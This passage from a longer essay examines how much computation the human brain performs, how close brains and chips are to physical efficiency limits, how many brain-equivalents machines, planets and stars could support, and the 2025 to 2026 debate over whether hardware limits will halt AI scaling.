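Even memory within the horizon would be hard to use. *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World* puts the number of bits accessible to any one experiment at about 10^122. In a rough model, a classical computer could search only about 10^61 of them before the expansion of space carried the rest out of reach.

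## How many human brains' worth of computation matter could support

Most writers on the subject express totals such as 10^40 operations per second in human brain-equivalents to make them easier to picture. One brain-equivalent is the computing rate assumed to match one brain. The unit is rough because nobody can measure this rate directly and estimates differ by a factor of 10,000 or more.

### Counting events at synapses

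The brain contains about 10^11 neurons, cells that signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. It also has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions where spikes pass from one neuron to the next. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known attempt to turn such counts into a computing rate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He consulted more than 30 experts and asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform every cognitive task the brain can, given the right software.

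Carlsmith's main method counts the spikes that arrive at synapses. If an average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, the brain's synapses receive a total of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second. A simple model needs about one FLOP to calculate a spike's effect on the receiving neuron, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the effect is more complicated. This gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, which also allows 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron for calculating when it fires. He expects this range to cover learning too, since many of the changes involved are slow. The estimate leaves out most chemical signals and other cell types, which he thinks would add little because they act more slowly or less precisely.

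The low firing rate matters a great deal here, and energy use gives some support for it. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) makes a rough calculation for the fruit fly. The oxygen its brain consumes can supply about 5 × 10^12 molecules per second of ATP, which cells use for energy. A spike uses about 9 million of these molecules, so the brain's 140,000 neurons can fire at most four times per second on average, and less often once other uses of energy are included.

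### Comparison with computer tasks and energy use

A second method scales up from a task that computers already do. In his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith uses an image-recognition network that needs 10^9 FLOPs per image. People recognise about ten images per second, which would take the network 10^10 FLOP/s. He guesses that fully human performance would need 100 times as much, and that the task occupies between 0.01 and 0.1 percent of the brain. The whole brain would then need 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. He calls his inputs "very made-up", and other guesses give 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

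Estimates of the brain's computation based on the retina span an even wider range. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, and scaling up from that gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain. Scaling up from neural networks that predict the retina's actual output gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s, although these networks may use many more operations than necessary.

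The Landauer limit gives a rough upper bound on how much computation the brain performs. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase 7 × 10^21 bits per second at body temperature. If each FLOP erased as many bits as in a present digital multiplier, the same power would allow about 10^19 FLOP/s. This isn't a strict bound, because a brain could in principle compute without erasing bits. The figure is probably far too high, though. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert points out that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its fibre, and he expects this to be very far from the theoretical limit.

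Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and he gives less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 is required. A single H100 chip from 2022 matches his central figure for one brain in FP16 operations, but it does not match a brain's memory.

Later estimates have not narrowed the range. *More than MACs* (2025) uses an average firing rate of 0.7 spikes per second and gets 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. At 20 watts, that is 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 operations per second, within Carlsmith's range. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gets 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and 6.24 × 10^18 by a second method. The first result assumes that all 86 billion neurons fire at their maximum rate of 1,000 to 2,000 times per second, which no living brain could sustain. At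 0.7 spikes per second, the same formula gives 6 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14. Sharma adopts 10^16 FLOP/s, give or take a factor of ten.

### How much computing living matter does

A 2025 dispute about the computing done by all life on Earth showed how strongly such figures depend on what counts as an operation. Philip Kurian had published very wide bounds on the number of operations life has performed since it began. His lower bound counts photons that protein fibres in cells emit collectively, while the upper bound assumes that all the mass-energy of living things goes into computing, as in Lloyd's ultimate laptop.

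Lloyd and Reilly (2025) tried to verify these numbers in *Natural Intelligence* and got very different ones. They count a "bio-op" whenever a chemical bond forms or breaks in a biological process. Photosynthesis captures 10^14 to 10^15 watts, and each bio-op takes roughly 0.1 to 1 electronvolts (1.6 × 10^-20 to 1.6 × 10^-19 joules), so life performs 10^33 to 10^35 bio-ops per second. Over four billion years, the total is 10^50 to 10^52, about ten orders of magnitude above Kurian's lower bound and eight to ten below his upper bound.

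For a single brain, their count depends on the level of detail:

- The information in the spikes alone amounts to a few times 10^12 operations per second.
- Counting each firing of a neuron or synapse gives 10^15 to 10^18.
- Counting each signalling molecule that a synapse releases or binds gives 10^19.

Applying the Margolus–Levitin bound to the mass-energy of a 1.4-kilogram brain, in the manner of Kurian's upper bound, would give nearly 10^51.

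Lloyd and Reilly estimate that the whole human body performs 10^20 to 10^22 bio-ops per second, about the same as their estimate for all the world's computers. Both estimates look doubtful. They assume that 1 to 10 percent of the body's 100 watts drives bio-ops, which by their own energy figures gives only 6 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^20 per second. For computers, they count at most 10^11 logical operations per second per processor, far fewer than a chip with billions of transistors performs. The AI hardware of 2026 alone can perform about 10^25 bit operations per second.

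These counts are all correct as descriptions of physical events, but most bond changes keep cells alive and have no direct part in thinking. A better basis for a brain-equivalent is the amount of computation needed to reproduce the brain's abilities, which is the quantity Carlsmith asks about.

### Is the brain close to its physical limits?

The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has claimed that the brain is about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within a factor of about ten of the efficiency limit for a computer of its size that erases information. If he is right, AI hardware that matches the brain's efficiency will have little room left to improve, unless it uses reversible computing or another exotic technology.

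He first estimates the energy needed for a reliable bit. Thermal noise easily flips a bit protected by only the Landauer limit, k_B T ln 2, so he assumes about one electronvolt, more than 50 times as much. He then treats a wire as a row of tiles about one nanometre long, each of which uses this much energy to pass on the bit. The result is 10^-13 joules per bit per millimetre, or a tenth of that for less reliable signals, which is close to the losses in real chips. At 10 bits per second, the brain's roughly one million kilometres of wiring would need about one watt.

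Synapses would need a similar amount. Cannell treats each synaptic event as an analog multiplication with up to eight bits of precision. To stand out from the noise, such a signal needs about 100,000 charge carriers at 0.1 electronvolts each. At 10^14 to 10^15 events per second, this comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt. He estimates that the brain actually uses about 10 watts.

He also explains why the brain is large and slow. If it were ten times narrower and used the same power, its surface would have to reach nearly 1,200 kelvins to radiate the heat. If it ran a thousand times faster, it would need 10 kilowatts. The first calculation overstates the difficulty, because a small brain need not cool itself by radiation. It would give off ten watts through one square centimetre, less than a tenth of what liquid cooling removes from the same area of a Rubin chip.

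### The replies on wires and erasure

In 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel organised a prize contest to check Cannell's claims. The physicist Steven Byrnes, one of the four winners, rejects the model of a wire as a row of tiles. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, he points out that the voltage rises at almost the same time all along a short wire, so the wire does not copy and erase a bit at every nanometre. Thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit over a distance.

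Byrnes attributes the losses in real wires to the voltage that transistors need. A signal of about 0.7 millivolts would stand out from the noise in a wire, but an ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch, and chips use the higher voltage for both. Since the loss rises with the square of the voltage, wires lose up to a million times more energy than necessary. Tiny voltage converters or mechanical switches could in principle let wires run at lower voltages, although Byrnes doubts that chipmakers will adopt them soon. He considers it a coincidence that Cannell's model gives nearly the right losses for present chips.

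*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reproduces another contestant's calculation, which tests the claim on an actual cable. A 100-metre coaxial cable receives one watt of signal at 5 gigahertz and loses 0.906 watts of it as heat. The remaining signal could in theory carry 160 billion bits per second, so the loss is about 6 × 10^-17 joules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure. This result rules out a universal minimum per millimetre, but the cable is far too thick for a chip or a brain, so there could still be a trade-off between a wire's thickness and its losses.

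The second dispute is over how much heat erasing a bit must produce. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by a contest winner who writes as DaemonicSigil, accepts that a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier but argues that a suitable erasure procedure can recover most of this energy. DaemonicSigil also sees no reason why multiplication has to be analog, and estimates that the minimum energy for multiplying two eight-bit numbers digitally is less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analog version.

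Cannell had cited Michael Frank, the reversible-computing researcher, to support his figure. In a comment on *time and energy costs to erase a bit*, Frank explained that he had meant conventional circuits, which discard the signal energy. He wrote that more elaborate procedures can come closer to the Landauer limit, but they generally take longer, and the equipment that controls them may itself use a lot of energy. This agrees with the experiments on single bits, in which the memory came close to the limit but the apparatus did not.

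In the comments on DaemonicSigil's essay, Cannell agreed that he should speak of limits for "conventional computation". Gietelink Oldenziel was sympathetic to Cannell at the start of the contest, but by the end he thought the tile model was probably invalid, though many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs were sensible.

The critics seem right about the physics. Whether the brain is near the energy-efficiency limit for conventional CMOS hardware depends largely on its computing rate, which is uncertain. At 10^15 FLOP/s and 20 watts, the brain performs 5 × 10^13 FLOPs per joule, about one percent of the estimated CMOS limit. At 10^17 FLOP/s, it would be at that limit.

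Cannell's argument about memory is stronger. The brain stores the strength of each connection in the synapse that uses it. By his estimate, a GPU that fetched 10^15 bits of connection strengths from memory 100 times per second would need 300 kilowatts for the wires alone. The CMOS estimate leaves out most of this traffic.

### Brain-equivalents per kilogram and per watt

The table assumes one brain needs 10^15 low-precision FLOP/s, or 10^17 bit operations per second at 100 bit operations per FLOP. The ranges in brackets reflect only Carlsmith's spread of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

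| Machine | Brain-equivalents per kilogram | Brain-equivalents per watt |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 0.7 (by definition) | 0.05 (by definition) |
| AI rack of 2026, peak rate | 1.4 (0.014 to 140) | 0.01 (0.0001 to 1) |
| Rack at the CMOS limit | 600 (6 to 60,000) | 5 (0.05 to 500) |
| Rod logic | 10^14 (10^12 to 10^16) | 2 × 10^5 (2 × 10^3 to 2 × 10^7) |
| Molecular locks | 6 × 10^11 (6 × 10^9 to 6 × 10^13) | 5 × 10^8 (5 × 10^6 to 5 × 10^10) |
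| Ultimate laptop | 5 × 10^33 (5 × 10^31 to 5 × 10^35) | 10^7 (10^5 to 10^9) |

The ranges leave out the smaller uncertainties in the conversion to bit operations and in the CMOS limit. The figures for the locks are probably about ten times too high. The laptop's figure per watt uses the 4 × 10^26 watts that Lloyd calculated for removing its errors.

By the central figures, a kilogram of the 2026 rack already computes about twice as fast as a kilogram of brain, but uses about five times as much energy for the same computation. The whole rack matches the computing speed of 2,500 brains at its peak rate, or about 230 at the 10^12 FLOPs per joule that Sharma considers realistic.

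The count is much lower when based on memory. If each synapse stores about five bits, as Cannell assumes, one brain needs 5 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^15 bits. The rack's fast memory holds 6 × 10^14 bits, enough for one brain at most. The rack could therefore run many copies of one brain-sized network, all using the same stored connections, but not hundreds of different networks. Carlsmith reports a similar limit in an earlier simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich. He could not store the 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths for his model brain, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step.

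The ultimate laptop has the same imbalance on a much larger scale. Its 2 × 10^31 bits could hold about 10^16 different brains, each running more than 10^17 times faster than a living brain.

A count of brain-equivalents is a poor guide to how many separate minds a machine might support. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) mainly counts individuals by the roles they fill, and notes that one model on one cluster of chips might serve as a hundred different virtual friends.

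### Planets and stars

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2003 argument that we may be living in a computer simulation, estimated that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform roughly 10^42 operations per second. At 10^15 operations per second per brain, that is 10^27 brain-equivalents, with a range from 10^25 to 10^29. Bostrom estimated that all the thoughts of every human who has ever lived would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations, which the computer could perform in a millionth of a second or less.

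The rate equals Bradbury's estimate for nested shells around a star, which would use 10^26 watts. A solid planet could not shed that much heat, because the surface of a body the size of Jupiter would have to reach about 13,000 kelvins, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. To reach this rate, the planet's matter would have to be spread out around a star, or its circuits would have to lose far less energy per operation.

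Sharma's *Cognitive Kardashev Scale* starts from power instead of mass. In 1964 the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed classifying civilisations by the power they can use, from a planet's sunlight (Type I) to the output of a star (Type II) or a galaxy (Type III). Sharma estimates the number of brains each type could support by multiplying its power by 10^12 FLOPs per joule and dividing by 10^16 FLOP/s per brain. The last column of the table uses the CMOS limit and Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s per brain instead.

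| Power source | Watts | Brain-equivalents, Sharma | Brain-equivalents at the CMOS limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's present energy use | 2 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^9 | 9 × 10^13 |
| Type I (planet) | 10^16 | 10^12 | 5 × 10^16 |
| Type II (star) | 3.8 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^27 |
| Type III (galaxy) | 4 × 10^37 | 4 × 10^33 | 2 × 10^38 |

All these figures assume that every watt goes into computing. Data centres used only about 0.24 percent of the world's energy in 2024, and much of that ran ordinary software. Sharma puts AI computing in 2024 at 10^5 to 10^7 brain-equivalents. The AI hardware in service in 2026 has a peak rate of about 15 million brain-equivalents, using Carlsmith's central figure for the brain's computation.

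Sharma also asks how much power it would take to give each of 10 billion people one brain-equivalent of computing. By his figures for 2026, it would take 10^14 watts, five times humanity's present energy use. With Carlsmith's central figure, it would take 10^13 watts. At the CMOS limit it would take about 2 gigawatts, the output of two large nuclear reactors, although uncertainty about the brain alone means it could be anywhere from 20 megawatts to 200 gigawatts.

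## Whether more operations give more intelligence

A builder can use extra computation to run a mind faster, run more minds at once, or run a larger or better mind. A count of brain-equivalents does not distinguish between these uses, although the physical limit that matters most is different for each.

### Faster, more numerous or larger minds

A single mind can think only as fast as it completes sequential steps. In present AI hardware, memory limits this speed long before arithmetic does. A comment on *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* gives the example of a network with 10^14 connections, about as many as the brain has synapses. Using each connection once per second requires reading about 10^14 bytes per second. A gaming GPU such as NVIDIA's 4090 reads 10^12 bytes per second, so the network needs a hundred of them, and most of their arithmetic circuits sit unused.

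The 2026 AI rack has the same imbalance. At four bits per connection, the network would fill 50 of the rack's 75 terabytes of memory. If all that memory were as fast as the memory beside the GPUs, the rack could read the whole network about 28 times per second, but its arithmetic circuits could process the network 12,600 times per second. About 450 copies sharing the stored connections could therefore each run as fast as a single copy. In machines much larger than a building, signal delay slows a single mind further.

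A faster mind also has to wait for the rest of the world. If half of a project's time goes into thinking and half into experiments, an infinitely fast thinker still needs half the original time to finish it.

Running more minds takes proportionally more energy, so their number depends on operations per joule and on how much heat the machine can shed. Minds with different connections also need separate memory. More hardware speeds up a task only as far as the work can be divided, as in AI training. The industry benchmark MLPerf measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set accuracy. NVIDIA (2026) reports that 1,024 of its GB300 GPUs, the generation before Rubin, took 8.03 minutes on the large language model DeepSeek-V3. In an earlier round, 8,192 GB300 GPUs took 2.02 minutes, according to 快科技's *MLPerf 6.0训练榜单公布* (2026). Eight times as many chips were only about four times as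 fast, although differences in software may explain part of this. The loss is small at first, and efficiency stayed above 97 percent from 256 to 1,024 Rubin GPUs.

For larger minds, training takes the most energy. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) uses the common estimate that training takes 6PD FLOPs, where P is the number of connection strengths (parameters) and D is the number of words or word fragments (tokens) in the training text. A network ten times larger that learns from ten times as much text therefore needs a hundred times as much computation. By the common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, training a network with 10^14 parameters would take 1.2 × 10^30 FLOPs. At the 10^12 FLOPs per joule that Sharma considers realistic for 2026, this would use about one percent of the world's yearly electricity production. At the estimated CMOS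 limit, it would use only about 70 gigawatt-hours. The training text would have 2 × 10^15 tokens, probably more than all the public text on the internet, so a shortage of text might limit training before energy does.

### Problems that speed barely helps

The value of extra operations depends on the problem. Suppose a planner faces n yes-or-no choices and must try every combination to find the right one. There are 2^n combinations, so each extra choice doubles the work. A machine that tests 10^18 combinations per second can cover about 85 choices in a year. A machine 10^32 times faster, which is most of the way from the 2026 rack to the ultimate laptop, can cover about 191. The gain is only 106 choices because 2^106 is close to 10^32. With 300 choices, even the faster machine would need about 6 × 10^32 years.

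A quantum computer needs only about √N steps to search N possibilities, as Lov Grover showed in 1996. Charles Bennett and three colleagues published a proof in 1997 that no quantum method needs substantially fewer if the problem has no structure to exploit. Making each step 10^32 times faster then lets the computer search problems with about 213 more binary choices. If the extra speed comes instead from 10^32 quantum computers that each search a share of the possibilities, the gain is again only 106 choices.

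| Steps needed for a problem of size n | Gain from a machine 10^32 times faster |
|---|---|
| n | Problems 10^32 times larger |
| n² | Problems 10^16 times larger |
| n³ | Problems 5 × 10^10 times larger |
| 2^(n/2), as in quantum search | 213 more choices |
| 2^n | 106 more choices |

Few practical problems require trying every combination, and a better method can help more than any plausible gain in hardware. In chess, a typical position allows about 35 moves. A program that examines 10^18 positions one by one can look nearly 12 moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately. A method called alpha-beta pruning skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. In the best case, the program needs to examine only the square root of the original number of positions, so it can look 23 moves ahead by examining the same 10^18 positions. Without pruning, reaching this depth in the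 same time would require a machine 10^18 times faster.

Better algorithms also help with problems where the number of steps does not grow exponentially. The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, needs about n log₂ n steps where the direct method needs n². For a billion data points, that is about 30 million times fewer steps. Hardware that doubled in speed every two years would take about 50 years to provide the same speedup.

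### Tasks that improve steadily with computation

Whether a larger computer helps can depend on the available algorithms. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy recalls that in about 2011 he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger, because the field lacked good algorithms. In 2020, results from the language model GPT-3 showed that simply training a larger network improved performance on many practical tasks.

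Takahashi and Hayashi describe this improvement with a commonly used formula:

ℓ(C) = ℓ_∞ + aC^(−α).

Here C is the computation used in training, ℓ is the model's prediction error in bits per token, ℓ_∞ is the part of language that no model can predict, and a and α are constants found by experiment. If α is 0.15, a plausible value for language models, 100 times as much computation halves the part of the error that training can remove. The gain from each additional joule falls as C^(−α−1), so after that increase an extra joule reduces the error by only 1/200 as much as it did before.

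Two language models from the open Pythia family, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, give a small example. Both were trained on the same text, so training the larger one took about 2.5 times as much computation. Takahashi and Hayashi cite the models' results on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The smaller model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 10.8 equally likely options, and the larger model's were as uncertain as a choice among 7.9.

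Gains in usefulness can stay large even as gains in prediction shrink, because a small improvement per step can make an unreliable system useful. If an AI system gets each step of a 100-step task right 99 percent of the time, it completes the whole task 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it completes the task 90 percent of the time.

The constants in the formula also reflect particular training methods, which can improve. A comment on *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* points out that the constants have changed over time, and that a human brain reaches a very high level of intelligence on at most 3 megawatt-hours of energy. Takahashi and Hayashi estimate that training the larger Pythia model took 7.3 × 10^9 joules, or 2 megawatt-hours. That is two thirds of the energy a brain uses while growing up, but the model is far less capable than an adult. The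 comparison leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain, but it suggests that better algorithms and hardware could achieve much more with the same energy.

### Thermodynamic definitions of intelligence

Some researchers have tried to derive a physical limit on intelligence itself. Takahashi and Hayashi propose two measures, one for learning and one for control. The first, "thermodynamic epiplexity per joule", counts how many bits about its environment an agent acquires per joule. If Z is the hidden structure of the environment and W the agent's internal state, the agent learns

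ΔI = I(W_after; Z | W_before) bits.

This is the information about Z that learning adds to the agent's state. A robot that finds out which of 1,024 equally likely mazes it is in has learned 10 bits.

Takahashi and Hayashi combine earlier theorems to show that an agent that releases an amount of heat Q can learn at most

ΔI ≤ Q/(k_B T ln 2).

At room temperature this is the familiar 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule. The proof assumes a constant temperature and an agent that reuses its memory, so that the memory's entropy is on average the same at the end of each round of learning as at the start. Takahashi and Hayashi also show that without the second assumption, an agent with free blank memory can copy n bits from its environment using reversible gates and, if it works slowly enough, release arbitrarily little heat. The bound holds again once the energy needed to prepare the blank memory is included.

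Even with these assumptions, the bound hardly restricts real learning. Filling all 6 × 10^14 bits of the rack's memory with new knowledge would have to release only 1.7 microjoules of heat, which the rack produces in less than 8 trillionths of a second. The bound also does not count the work of finding out what to store. If the hidden structure is a 256-bit key that encrypts everything the agent sees, the bound would allow the agent to learn the key while releasing only 7 × 10^-19 joules of heat, although finding it by trial could take up to 2^256 attempts. For experiments where researchers do not have access to the hidden structure Z, Takahashi and Hayashi recommend a related measure that counts only the structure a learner can find with a given amount of computation.

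A second proposed measure, "empowerment per joule", divides an agent's control over its surroundings by the energy its actions take. An agent that can reliably bring about any of eight distinguishable outcomes has three bits of empowerment. The Landauer limit is a plausible yardstick for this measure, but there is no proof that it applies.

Takahashi and Hayashi intend both measures for comparing systems under the same conditions. In their Pythia example, the larger model saves 4.5 × 10^8 bits when compressing a billion tokens of text, or about 0.1 bits for each extra joule of training. This figure cannot be compared with the Landauer limit because the number of tokens is arbitrary. With the same models, a trillion tokens would give a thousand times as many bits per joule.

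Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, starts from performance instead. He defines intelligence I as a weighted sum of scores on a list of tasks, each between 0 and 1, and divides a machine's power by I to get the watts per unit of intelligence, Φ. He then assumes that

I ≤ αN,

where N is the number of irreversible bit operations the task requires and α is the most intelligence each operation can yield. If the machine releases F times the Landauer limit per operation and runs for a time τ, it follows that

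Φ ≥ F k_B T ln 2/(ατ).

The algebra is straightforward, so the result depends on the assumption. Perrier justifies it by arguing that planning means comparing possible futures and then merging or overwriting them, which destroys information. But a reversible computer can use Bennett's method to copy its decision and then run backwards, clearing the rejected plans without destroying information, so it is doubtful that greater intelligence always needs more irreversible operations. The value of α is also unknown, because it depends on the best program anyone could ever write. Perrier acknowledges that he assumes the link between intelligence and irreversibility, and that it is unclear how widely the link applies.

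His paper has two other theorems that relate intelligence per unit of energy or power to the probability and complexity of changes in the machine. These appear to be wrong as stated, because the units on the two sides do not match.

*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) gives a third definition: the useful work an agent brings about per unit of information it irreversibly processes. This work includes large effects set off by small actions, so a simple thermostat that switches a power station on and off might score higher than a mathematician. All three definitions measure some kind of efficiency, and none sets a maximum on how capable a machine can become.

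### Will hardware limits stop AI soon?

The computer scientist Tim Dettmers argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) that AI is already close to its physical limits. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do everything people can, including, in his view, physical work. He holds that steady progress in any field needs exponentially growing resources. Exponentially better GPUs supplied them for years, but by his account GPU performance per cost peaked around 2018. Later gains came from features that engineers could add only once, such as faster memory and 16-, 8- and 4-bit arithmetic. Moving data still takes a lot of time and energy, however small transistors become. Dettmers expected improvements at the level of whole racks to run out in 2026 or 2027, and thought AI models could keep scaling for "maybe one, maybe two more years".

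Dan Fu, who leads work on GPU software at Together AI, replied the same month. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Leading training runs often use only about 20 percent of their chips' peak arithmetic rate, and models in everyday use often use less than 10 percent. Fu also pointed out that the models of the time had been trained on older hardware, so they did not yet reflect the effect of the newest chips and largest clusters. The two debated in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where both recommended using AI agents for real work. Fu said that agents could already help write the GPU software that would raise utilisation.

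By Fu's figures, the unused capacity of chips is large but limited. Raising utilisation from 20 to 100 percent would make training five times as fast, equal to about five years of hardware progress at 40 percent a year. Everyday use could in theory gain more than tenfold. But some of this capacity cannot be used, because a chip cannot keep all its arithmetic circuits busy while it waits for data from memory.

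Benchmarks from 2026 show that GPUs are still improving. NVIDIA reports that Rubin GPUs trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as GB300 GPUs in November's MLPerf results. In September's test of running trained models, Rubin was 95 percent faster, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026).

Energy use gives Dettmers more support. Builders allow about 227 kilowatts for a Rubin rack, compared with 120 to 140 for a GB300 rack with the same number of GPUs. If both racks drew these amounts during training, the work per joule would hardly have improved. The comparison is rough, because racks do not always draw their maximum. The previous step, from GB200 to GB300, also fits his description. 快科技 attributes a gain of up to 1.6-fold to four-bit arithmetic, more memory and a higher power ceiling. Dettmers lists four-bit arithmetic as a one-off feature, and a higher power ceiling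 does not make a chip more efficient.

Other results support Fu's view. HardverFokusz.hu reports that software alone made NVIDIA's systems up to 1.6 times as fast between two rounds of the benchmark in 2026. Koparkar reports that in NVIDIA's own tests on AI agent tasks, Rubin racks reduced the cost per token 35-fold compared with GB300 racks. Much of this gain comes from moving data through the rack more efficiently, which Dettmers had named as the main remaining source of progress. The gain is therefore compatible with his forecast, but much larger than his essay suggests.

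The analyst Dylan Patel makes a broader case for such gains in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*. He argues that designing models, software and chips together can combine many twofold improvements into a hundredfold one. A hundredfold gain would take about seven twofold improvements, and engineers could make each only once. But computing efficiency has also risen since the 1940s largely through steps that nobody could repeat, such as replacing vacuum tubes with transistors, so using up one improvement does not show that no others will follow.

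On the evidence so far, Fu seems closer to the truth about the next few years. AI models also kept improving quickly in 2026, although Dettmers had suggested Google's Gemini might mark the start of a plateau. His scaling forecast extends to the end of 2027 and could still prove right if money or electricity runs short. But the obstacles he describes come mostly from current technology and its cost. Even ordinary silicon chips could become about 240 times more efficient than Rubin, by the central estimate of the CMOS limit.

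Dettmers also argues that an AI could not improve itself without limit, because each further improvement would take exponentially more resources. The bounds on energy and memory also imply that any such process must end, but not that it would end near the human level, since the brain's size and energy use reflect what a body can feed and carry.
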